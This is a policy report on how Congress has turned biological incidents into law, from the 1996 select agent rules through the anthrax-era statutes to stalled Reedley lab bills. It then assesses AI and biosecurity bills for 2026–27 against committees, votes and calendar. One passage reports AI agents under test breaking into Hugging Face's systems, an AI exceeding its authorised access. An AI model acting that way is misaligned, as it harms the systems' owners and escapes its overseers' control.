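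Congress had no bill pending on the subject. The two bills that addressed the Harris case most directly appeared ten months later, within a week of each other. The *Biological Weapons Enhanced Penalties Act of 1996*, a House bill, would have made it a crime to try to acquire a biological agent under false pretenses, as Harris had done. It contained no rules for suppliers. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a broader bill on 12 March 1996 with five cosponsors from both parties. It would have required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer.

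Hatch explained in the Congressional Record (1996) why he thought a statute was necessary. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had the power to write such rules, and two task forces had studied the question, but a CDC official had just told his committee that proposed rules were at least six months away. Federal rules were also stricter for shipping plant and animal diseases across state lines than for shipping human diseases. The bill gave HHS 90 days to issue interim rules and 360 days to finish.

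Hatch's text became law 43 days after he introduced it, as section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. It passed that quickly because Congress was about to finish the larger bill, which it had been working on since the Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate held its final debate on 17 April (*Terrorism Prevention Act*, Congressional Record, 1996), and President Clinton signed the act a week later. In that debate Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, tried to send the bill back to negotiators to add wiretap powers. He failed, but Congress enacted several of those powers in 2001.

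The speed left a gap in the law. The findings in Hatch's bill called for regulating both the transfer and the possession of dangerous agents, but its operative clauses covered only transfers. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving a listed agent, but someone who already had a pathogen, or grew one from a natural source, did not have to tell anybody.

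The effect was visible by 1999, when Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, opened a hearing by noting that about 120 facilities had registered, against an estimate of 200 to 300 (House Committee on Commerce, *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, 1999). He suspected that many laboratories were ignoring the rules. An inspector could prove a violation only by catching someone sending or receiving an agent.

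Hatch's drafting has lasted, though. When HHS lists an agent, the first criterion it must consider is the effect of exposure on human health, and the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, still states that criterion in nearly his words. Text passed in a hurry may set the framework for decades.

### Two years of argument before the anthrax letters

At the 1999 hearing, James Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's terrorism section, described a forthcoming Clinton administration proposal to address the gap in the 1996 law. It would make it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, possess a listed agent without registering, handle agents recklessly, or fake a biological threat. It would also ban certain people, such as felons, from possessing listed agents.

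One of the cases the FBI supplied was that of Thomas Leahy, whom Wisconsin police arrested in 1997 for shooting his stepson. They found a laboratory in his basement where he had made ricin, a poison from castor beans. Prosecutors could not easily prove that he meant to use the ricin as a weapon. Robert Burnham of the FBI testified that they had no clear basis for a successful case until tests showed that Leahy had also put a mixture of nicotine poison and solvent into a spray bottle.

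Opponents raised objections similar to those made against today's bills. Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would pay if vaccine laboratories had to meet the security standards of nuclear weapons laboratories. He also accused someone in the administration of removing the CDC's objections from its testimony the day before. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, argued that policing laboratories would damage the CDC's cooperation with researchers. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, warned instead that if members did not settle the matter calmly, they would end up with a "72-hour solution" after an attack.

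Earlier biological incidents did not settle whether bills already drafted became law. Biden introduced S. 3202, a bill on biological weapons, on 12 October 2000 (Congressional Record, 2000). It went to the Judiciary Committee and died when that Congress ended a few months later.

### The anthrax letters and the USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001. Section 817 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not justified by a peaceful purpose. It also barred felons, fugitives and several other groups from possessing listed agents. According to the Congressional Record (2001), Biden told the Senate that the section was based on S. 3202 and that the old law had hindered several FBI investigations.

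The dates complicate the case that the 2001 anthrax attacks carried a shelved text on biological weapons into law. A U.S. House draft of the antiterrorism bill (2001), stamped 5 October, already had a section on biological weapons. Only one anthrax case was publicly known by then, and officials first suggested that it might be natural. The Senate passed its version of the bill on 11 October and the House passed another the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001). An aide to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, opened a letter full of anthrax spores on 15 October.

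The hijackings of 11 September therefore explain why a large antiterrorism bill was moving through Congress, and probably why it covered biological weapons. The anthrax letters can explain why nobody removed the biological weapons section. They may also have led members to accept a broader offense than they would have in 1999, but the sequence of drafts alone cannot establish that.

After Section 817 became law, the government still did not know who had anthrax. The senator who opened a U.S. Senate hearing a few weeks later complained that people could hold dangerous pathogens "with very few restrictions". Members had many remedies to choose from. The Congressional Record Index's *Biological Weapons* (2001) lists more than 50 bills for that year.

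One of them, the *Deadly Biological Agent Control Act of 2001*, would have required the U.S. government to certify every research facility holding dangerous agents. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, both California Democrats, wanted such a rule in the main bioterrorism bill. In an article making the case, they proposed civil penalties of up to $500,000.

### The Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act

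That main bill became the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which Bush signed on 12 June 2002. It required laboratories that possessed or used a listed agent to register, and the Justice Department to check the people who would have access. Congress set the maximum civil penalty for an organization at $500,000, as Feinstein and Schiff had wanted, but chose registration over certification. The Act's rules took effect on 7 February 2003, sixteen months after the first anthrax case.

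Much of the 2002 act dealt with money for drug stockpiles, hospitals and state health departments. These parts extended the Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act, which Congress had passed in November 2000. Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, were the main Senate sponsors of the earlier law and also worked on the 2002 act. The earlier law had already settled which agencies would run the programs, so after the attack members could concentrate on how much to spend.

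Scientists were less happy with the controls. Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* describes a Congress that "wasted little time cranking out new laws" aimed at laboratories. The objections Stupak and Waxman had raised in 1999 were still reasonable, but fewer members were willing to vote because of them.

The laws probably did not fit the crime. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in a registered government laboratory and had a legitimate reason to possess anthrax, so neither Section 817 nor registration would have stopped him.

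Presidents Bush and Obama dealt with that problem without a new statute. According to *Bioterrorism*, the Federal Select Agent Program's official history of the rules on listed agents, Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009. Obama issued a further order in 2010. A 2012 rule set stricter standards for the most dangerous listed agents, known as Tier 1.

### Tokyo and the defense bill

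No relevant American bill had been drafted when Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, held hearings on the cult over the following year. He and two Republicans, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Pete Domenici of New Mexico, then proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill. Clinton signed the bill on 23 September 1996.

The Nunn–Lugar–Domenici provisions had the Defense Department train and equip local police, firefighters and medical workers to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. They met little resistance, probably because they helped cities and imposed no duty on chemical companies or laboratories. Reynolds told the 1999 hearing that the program prepared the country "to respond to a completed act", and he wanted laws that would also prevent one.

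Congress banned the possession of chemical weapons in October 1998, more than three and a half years after the attack. The ban was part of an omnibus spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government running. The ban also implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that countries had begun signing in 1993. The attack gave the treaty's supporters a strong argument, but they would have needed the legislation anyway.

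### Incidents that produced little or nothing

When members of the Rajneeshee commune poisoned diners in The Dalles, Oregon, with Salmonella in 1984, health investigators first suspected careless food handlers. The public learned about a year later that the poisoning was deliberate, after the commune's leader accused his own aides. Policymakers and the public therefore did not find out at the same time, which is a feature of Birkland's focusing events. Congress first made biological weapons a federal crime in May 1990, to carry out a 1972 treaty. Salmonella is still not a listed agent, because diagnostic laboratories handle it routinely and it seldom kills.

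The ricin letters, by contrast, were widely known immediately. People mailed ricin or castor beans to the White House, senators and other officials in 2003, 2004, 2013, 2018 and 2020. Nobody died, and prosecutors already had the law they needed, so sponsors had no obvious legal gap to point to. A Mississippi man who mailed ricin to President Obama in 2013, for example, received 25 years in prison under the existing statute.

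Congress did fix one defect, apparently because of a court case rather than a letter. When HHS reorganized its regulations, it left ricin outside the ban on possession by felons and other restricted people, according to the bill-tracking site Causes' *Should Possession of Toxins Like Ricin Be a Crime?* (2019). A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge in 2018 because of the error. The correction, printed in the Congressional Record as *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019), was before the Senate on 16 May 2019 and became law on 25 July without being attached to a larger bill. Few members have a reason to oppose restoring a rule that everybody thought was already in force.

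The clearest case of a suitable bill going unused came after the laboratory lapses of 2014. In June the CDC disclosed that its staff might have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom in Maryland, and the CDC revealed that it had also sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain. In 2009 Kennedy and Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced a bill on laboratory safety. It would also have renewed the program on listed agents, whose legal authorization had expired in 2007, according to ISHN's *Congress moves to bolster safety of biological research labs* (2009). The Scientist described an earlier version that would have required safety training in the most secure laboratories and a system for reporting breaches.

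Burr was still a senator in 2014, but Kennedy had died, and Congress passed nothing like their bill. The CDC stopped shipments from its secure laboratories, and that October the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Because the agencies at fault could correct themselves, members of Congress could hold a hearing and leave the rest to the agencies. The following year the Defense Department discovered that it had been shipping live anthrax to laboratories in many states and abroad, but this did not lead to a law on laboratory safety either.

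No agency backed the laboratory in Reedley. A city code officer found it in December 2022, in a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Sixteen months later, California Representatives Jim Costa, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a Republican, introduced a bill. Its main requirement was that sellers of highly infectious agents keep a logbook, according to LegiScan's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2024* (2024). The bill never left the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In April 2025 Costa introduced a smaller bill to train local officers to recognize such laboratories, and in October he and David Valadao, a California Republican, reintroduced the logbook bill as H.R. 5747.

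Early in 2026 the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas that investigators linked to the Reedley operation. O'Donovan's work on floods suggests that a second event should help a waiting bill, and the sponsors responded to this one. On 11 February six members from both parties asked for an immediate hearing and a committee vote, according to Rep. Jim Costa's office (2026). Ripon Advance's *Kiley seeks action on stalled bill to end illegal bio labs* reported that the bill had not moved since its introduction. Like the AI bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes first.

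Kiley complained on the House floor that nobody monitors for other laboratories of this kind. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, similarly attributes recent seizures of smuggled biological samples more to luck than to design. The general law has not changed. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the rules on listed agents were still the only part of federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties.

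### How often an incident leads to a law

Eight incidents are described here, counting the ricin letters as one and the Reedley and Las Vegas laboratories as another. Three of them led to new statutes within two years. That proportion is too high to use as a forecast, because the list includes only well-known events, and biological incidents usually lead to a police investigation but no new law. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* reports 22 criminal investigations involving biological materials in 1997 and 112 in 1998. Many concerned threats or hoaxes, and Congress passed no new controls on biological agents until the autumn of 2001.

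Crediting a law to one incident is also harder than official histories suggest. The select agent program's own account says that Congress passed section 511 as a result of the plague order and does not mention Oklahoma City. Three years after the law passed, Stupak, a member of the responsible committee, mistakenly told the 1999 hearing that the rules came from a man who had obtained botulism rather than plague. A large attack also raises attention, quiets opponents and creates a legislative vehicle all at once, and three successes are far too few to separate these effects.

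How long section 817 took to become law depends on where one starts counting. It took 45 days from the hijackings, more than a year from when Biden introduced S. 3202, and longer still from the administration's first proposals.

### The five tests against the record

The bills that passed did not fit their incidents much better than those that failed. The Burr–Kennedy bill dealt with almost exactly what went wrong in 2014, and the Reedley bill was written for its own incident, but neither passed. The anthrax laws passed although, on the FBI's later account, they would not have affected the attacker. A sponsor needs a plausible fit on the day of the vote, and Congress often votes before investigators know what happened.

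*Having a text ready* helped, but Congress managed without one in 1996. Section 511 went from introduction to signature in six weeks because it could be attached to a larger bill that was about to pass. It did not cover possession, and Congress took more than five years to fix that, which suggests that preparation affects the quality of a law more than its chance of passing. Older text can also be reused, as Biden's bill had lapsed with its Congress and he could still use it a year later.

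*Powerful sponsors* made a larger difference. Hatch chaired the committee handling the antiterrorism bill. Nunn was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee when he amended the defense bill, Domenici chaired the Budget Committee, and Biden had chaired the Judiciary Committee. Costa and Kiley, however, had to write to the chairman of Energy and Commerce to ask for a hearing.

The record offers little guidance on how *strength of opposition* would affect AI bills. The main opponents of the biological laws were scientists and a public health agency reluctant to become a regulator. They won delays in calm years and lost in 2001 and 2002. None of these bills faced companies with the money and access that AI developers have now, so opposition to AI bills may not collapse after an incident as it did after the anthrax letters.

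*An available route* mattered in every success, but not every route was a must-pass bill. The annual defense bill carried the training program, and a spending bill carried the chemical weapons ban. Sections 511 and 817 passed as part of antiterrorism bills, each of which Congress was determined to pass because of a larger attack. The 2002 act was a standalone bill. If a biological incident happened without a larger attack, sponsors of the drafted bills could not count on a crisis bill and would depend more on the defense bill's calendar.

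### Whom the laws regulated

After these incidents, Congress restricted only people who made, held, sent or received dangerous agents. It did not restrict the companies that sold incubators, growth media or textbooks, although Leahy presumably needed some of these in his basement. Nor did it restrict the delivery firms that carried the vials, although Stupak wanted to start with them.

Congress can regulate suppliers. On the same day in March 1996 that Hatch introduced his bill on biological agents, Feinstein introduced one on methamphetamine. It would have fined chemical supply houses up to $250,000 if, after a warning, they sold ingredients to people who made the drug, and lengthened sentences for possessing specialized glassware with intent to make it. Congress enacted a related law that October. But Feinstein could cite 589 illegal laboratories found in two California counties in 1995,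 many of them using the same few products. The case for regulating suppliers rested on a steady count of harm, the kind of indicator Kingdon described, rather than on one shocking event.

DNA suppliers fit the older pattern fairly well because they may ship the dangerous material itself, as the Maryland supplier did to Harris. But an AI developer sells a general tool that millions of people use for other purposes. Congress has never put a duty on that kind of company because of a single biological incident, so a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act would be asking it to do something new.

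## Congress in 2026 and 2027: the AI incidents, the votes and the calendar

Congress's response to an AI incident in 2026 is the closest available test of how it might treat the AI bills after a biological incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress offered bills, and senior senators tried to negotiate one of their own, but those talks had stopped without a bill by the end of September.

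### From the breach to the stalled talks

The prospects for an AI bill were already poor in June. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the November election, when they might have more control over the text. Asked whether Congress could pass an AI bill this year, Senator Cantwell answered, "It's June." Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley, did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory.

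After the breach, sponsors of bills on AI systems that act on their own had an obvious example to cite. Lieu and Moran introduced their Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Kennedy's similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, left control of the switch to the companies. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes other bills. One from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and another from Trahan would create a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have NIST write security standards for organizations that use agents.

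None of these bills would do much about a man who asks a chatbot for help with a toxin, so passing one in September would have left the federal gap on AI and biological weapons unchanged.

The Senate draft was broader, and for a few days it seemed to be advancing. On 10 September Gold thought senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go, though Gold still considered it the most likely route to action this year.

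Public alarm about AI was high. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 14 September, AI-related shares fell around the world after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Thune told reporters that day that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country in the AI race.

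Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the negotiators were discussing letting the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. They had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model. Reuters could not find out which precautions would count as reasonable.

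On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could only cause more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

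By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so his committee could not vote on it before the lame-duck session.

On the same day, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Members who wanted to wait could cite it as a reason, much as they could have cited a weaker substitute bill, and the president did not need a vote in Congress to make it.

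The breach opened what Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer call an agenda window, but not a decision window. The majority leader, the committee chair and a senior Democrat all wanted a bill, but they stopped because they could not agree on its text before the election. The FRONTIER Act and two kill-switch bills were also competing with their draft for attention.

This is one case, and it is hard to interpret because the same senators might have kept talking in a year without an election. Public attention did not fade when the talks stopped. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly of data centers near their homes.

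### What a biological attack would change

The July breach did no physical harm, so members who preferred to wait did not have to answer to anyone who had been hurt. After a biological attack, they would have to answer to victims, and the representatives of the city where it happened would demand a response.

A biological incident would also weaken some of the arguments made in September. Paul objected to a mandate that might apply to every product containing AI. That objection would not apply to a bill on DNA orders and would have little force against a duty limited to biological weapons. Reuters reported that Trump said on 14 September that the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies. After an attack, prosecutors would have plenty of laws to use against the attacker, but they might struggle to name a federal law that the AI company had broken.

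An attack would not settle the dispute over state laws. The Senate draft would have blocked states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks, and Democrats who want stricter state laws to survive would still want that after an attack. Sponsors could drop this preemption provision, but the industry would then have much less reason to support the bill.

A member who wanted to act after the breach had to choose among AI bills, but after a poisoning could also turn to the bills on DNA orders and laboratory research. A biological attack therefore seems more likely than the breach to produce a law, though not necessarily an AI law.

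### Three fast routes

In the House, the fastest route is suspension of the rules. The Speaker lets a member call up a bill, members debate it for 40 minutes without amending it, and it passes if two-thirds of those voting agree. No committee has to approve the bill first, so the House could pass one within a day or two of an attack. H.R. 3029, the bill on standards for DNA screening, passed this way in July. If the majority party cannot get two-thirds, it can have the Rules Committee set the terms of debate instead, and the bill then needs only a simple majority.

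The Senate's equivalent is unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, as Paul's did with Kennedy's bill. Any senator could stop Paul's Risky Research Review Act the same way.

The majority leader can still bring up a bill after an objection, but he has to file a motion to end debate, let a day pass, win 60 votes and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can insist on this twice, once on whether to take up the bill and once on the bill itself, so one senator can use up a week or more of floor time. The Senate could spare a week in March more easily than in late December.

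The remaining route is to attach the text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill. Members vote on the whole package, so a senator who dislikes one clause has to decide whether to vote against the entire bill over it. However, the people who write the final defense bill generally accept outside text only if party leaders and the chairs of the committees responsible for the subject approve it.

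A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia this autumn showed how quickly attachment can work. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to chief executive Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members, according to Lau and colleagues.

Three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China had been in the works for months. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put them in the defense bill. That was 35 days after the first story.

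A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a similar measure from the defense bill. The measure's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million against him. Nvidia lost much of its influence in Congress because of the scandal, and by then the sponsors had text ready. They still had to make concessions. One of the three bills originally banned foreign equipment makers from servicing certain machines in China, but the final version lets them do so with American permission.

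AI safety bills lack some of the advantages the chip bills had. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions, and Trump had often said that China should not get the most advanced chips. The chip bills also reduce companies' sales in a rival country, while the FRONTIER Act would regulate what American companies do at home.

### AI and biosecurity in this year's defense bill

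By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Published summaries of the two versions list no general duty on frontier developers or DNA suppliers.

The closest provision is section 1654 of the Senate committee's version. It would have the Secretary of Defense develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar the department from buying models that don't comply with it, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). Companies could still sell noncompliant models to other customers. Even so, the section would give the government a written standard for biological risk that a later bill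 could apply more widely.

Section 882 of the Senate committee's bill would stop defense contractors from giving digital sequences of synthetic DNA, RNA or proteins to foreign entities of concern, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Field's comparison of the House and Senate versions also lists a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents within the Defense Department. The House committee's biotechnology provisions include a trial of wastewater monitoring for pathogens at some military bases, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026).

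Section 236 of the House bill, quoted in Fleetwood's hostile newsletter article *'Waiver' in Defense Bill OK's More U.S. Military Gain-of-Function Experiments*, would also bar the Defense Department from funding gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens or any institution that conducts it. The Secretary could waive the ban for a project by finding that a waiver is in the national interest and notifying the armed services committees 30 days ahead. The section is narrower than Paul's bill, which covers every federal agency and gives the decision to an independent board.

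Senators can also propose changes when the bill reaches the floor. One submitted an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which means a senator could call it up later. The amendment defines the antitrust laws, so it may have a similar purpose to S. 5105, the bill on sharing information about AI risks.

Last year's defense bill is a guide to which AI provisions tend to survive. It created a committee of senior Pentagon officials on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Negotiators left out a proposal to preempt state AI laws although Trump supported it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On this evidence, the defense bill is a good place for rules about what the Pentagon buys and what foreign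 rivals can obtain, but a duty of care for every frontier developer would be unusual there.

As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so section 1654 and the other biosecurity provisions could still drop out.

### The calendar

Federal funding runs out after 11 December. Negotiators are discussing a stopgap that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Democrats want the stopgap to restrict money for offensive military operations against Iran. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that leaders of both parties were considering combining the defense and funding bills so that both would pass.

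The defense bill is less certain to pass than usual. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified total defense spending as the largest dispute, followed by Iran. If Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January, it will lapse with all other pending bills.

| Date | Event | What it means for a waiting bill |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Last day of current federal funding | A stopgap could carry a short text that leaders of both parties accept |
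| December 2026 | Expected final votes on the defense bill | Adding text becomes very hard once negotiators release the final version |
| 3 January 2027 | This Congress ends | Every bill that has not passed both chambers lapses |
| Late March 2027, if Congress adopts the stopgap under discussion | Funding runs out again | The new Congress has its first must-pass bill |
| About June 2027 | The armed services committees write the next defense bill | Committee members can add text |
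| About December 2027 | Final votes on that defense bill | Negotiators can accept text from other committees |

The dates for the next defense bill assume that Congress keeps to this year's schedule, in which both committees released their versions in June.

Sponsors can reintroduce a bill in a day in a new Congress, but it has to start over. H.R. 3029 would need a second House vote, and Paul's bill would need another committee vote. Many committees spend about the first month choosing members and adopting rules, so after a biological incident in January, sponsors could reintroduce their bills before the committees were ready to consider them.

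Congress can still pass large laws in a lame-duck session. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects, dates from September. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, sending it to the president. Kennedy's prediction that an AI bill would probably be impossible in the lame duck therefore seems to rest more on the lack of an agreed text than on a lack of time.

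### The votes from January

Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, by 1 December they held 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44, counting independents who sit with the Democrats. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
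| Pass the House by majority | 218 | 259 | None |
| Pass the House under suspension | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after that | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would need 28 Republican votes to override a veto. Suspending the rules and overriding a veto both require two-thirds of the members voting, so absences would lower the number of votes needed. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes even when senators are absent.

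Democrats will hold a comfortable majority in the next House, with 259 seats, but it depends on party unity. Forty-six Democrats voted for the permitting bill although some of their leaders opposed it. If as many defected on an AI bill, the party would have 213 votes, five short of a majority. AI companies have the money to seek those defections.

Senate Republicans Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy all worked for some kind of AI safety law in 2026. Their votes and those of 56 Democrats would total exactly 60. But the four backed three different texts: Kennedy's kill-switch bill, Hawley's bill on federal testing, and the draft that Thune and Cruz negotiated. A Democratic sponsor would have to find one text that all four could accept, or replace some of them with other Republicans.

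An override is harder to win in the Senate, where it needs 11 Republicans, a quarter of the Republican senators. In the House it needs 31, about 18% of the Republicans there.

### Who will control the committees

Jeffries is set to become Speaker in January. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

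House Democrats are divided over a similar idea. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee on AI, a temporary House panel on one subject. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. After a biological attack, a select committee could immediately hold hearings covering AI, DNA sales and laboratories, subjects that the House now divides among several committees. But the House often creates select committees without the power to send bills to the floor, in which case the Energy and Commerce Committee might still decide what happened to the FRONTIER Act and the DNA bill.

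Democrats had not chosen committee chairs by early December, but senior members usually take those posts when their party wins. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring names Warner as a possible chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If Cantwell and Warner become chairs, their AI outlines will matter more than they did in 2026, because a chair can turn an outline into a committee bill and schedule the vote. Cantwell's outline would require developers to report failures of critical safeguards promptly, which might cover a foiled plot that the state laws miss.

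The sponsors of the bills most relevant to biology face mixed prospects. Trahan will be in the majority, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in November. If she advances her revised version without Obernolte, she will need other Republicans to get it through the Senate. Paul will lose his chairmanship and his Democratic partner on the Risky Research Review Act, Gary Peters of Michigan, who did not seek re-election. Peters's successor, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned on banning superintelligence and creating an independent AI safety agency.

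Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. His agenda includes independently verified safety standards, fines for violating them and protection for AI whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act lacks whistleblower protections, so he could offer them as an amendment, using text California has already enacted. He knows the arguments against these bills better than most members of Congress. But as a new member he will not control a committee, so he will need someone else to arrange the vote.

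A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could also shape the first days after an incident. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair the caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out quickly what caused an AI failure and inform Congress's response. The plan covers systems that malfunction or are compromised. A chatbot that gave a poisoner accurate advice might not fit either category, so the caucus would have to decide whether its plan covered such an attack.

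Democrats also plan extensive investigations of AI companies and the administration. After an attack, committees could demand the developer's records and question its executives without the president's consent or any Republican votes. Hearings could produce evidence for a bill but could also delay it past the weeks when it might have passed.

### The president

Trump asked more of AI companies during 2026, but he kept his requests voluntary. Even his June order on a 30-day review of new models met resistance inside the administration, Semafor reported. Reuters read his September remark about existing powers as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. The accord two weeks later called for the companies to accept outside auditors but did not commit him to any legislation.

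He has been more willing to impose binding rules on biology. His administration banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in July and required checks on DNA orders by federally funded researchers in November. A bill that extended those checks to every buyer would build on his own policy, so he could sign it after an attack without reversing himself. The FRONTIER Act would be a larger change for him, though a version of it could include two things he might want, the emergency power for his Secretary of Commerce and the displacement of state laws. Trahan's revision would displace fewer state laws, so he would be more likely to veto it.

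Timing also affects the president's power to stop a bill. While Congress is in session, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if he does neither. If Congress adjourns for good within those ten days, he can block the bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress cannot override him. A bill that Congress finished in the last days of December 2026 would face that risk.

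In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate completed the override 81 to 13, nine days after the veto. Members of both parties were defending a bill that Congress passes every year, so an AI or biosecurity measure would have a better chance of surviving a veto inside a defense bill than on its own.

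## Which bill would move after which incident

From January, Democrats will decide which AI and biosecurity bills reach a vote, but to become law a bill will need the votes of four Republican senators and a president willing to sign it. Which bill could win those votes would depend on the facts of the incident. A chatbot log found on a poisoner's laptop would help the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, but a laboratory worker's infection would not.

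### Eight measures against the five tests

The table rates each measure good, fair or poor on the five tests and lists the measures from most to least likely to become law within 18 months of an incident they fit. The ratings and the order are this report's judgment, and they assume an incident in early 2027, after sponsors have reintroduced their bills. A good rating for opposition means the measure has few determined opponents.

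| Measure | Fit with the incident | Readiness of the text | Sponsors with power | Strength of opposition | Route and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for DNA screening (H.R. 3029) | Fair. It concerns DNA orders but would have required nothing of the seller. | Good. The House passed it in July 2026. | Fair. Both parties back it, but the chairman who spoke for it loses his post in January. | Good. No company would have to do anything. | Good. The House could pass it again in a day. |
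| Mandatory DNA screening (S. 3741) | Good if the attacker ordered DNA, poor if he did not. | Fair. No committee has voted on it, and the House has a rival text. | Fair. It has sponsors from both parties, but few members treat it as urgent. | Good. Several DNA suppliers want it. | Fair. It needs a committee vote or a place in the defense bill. |
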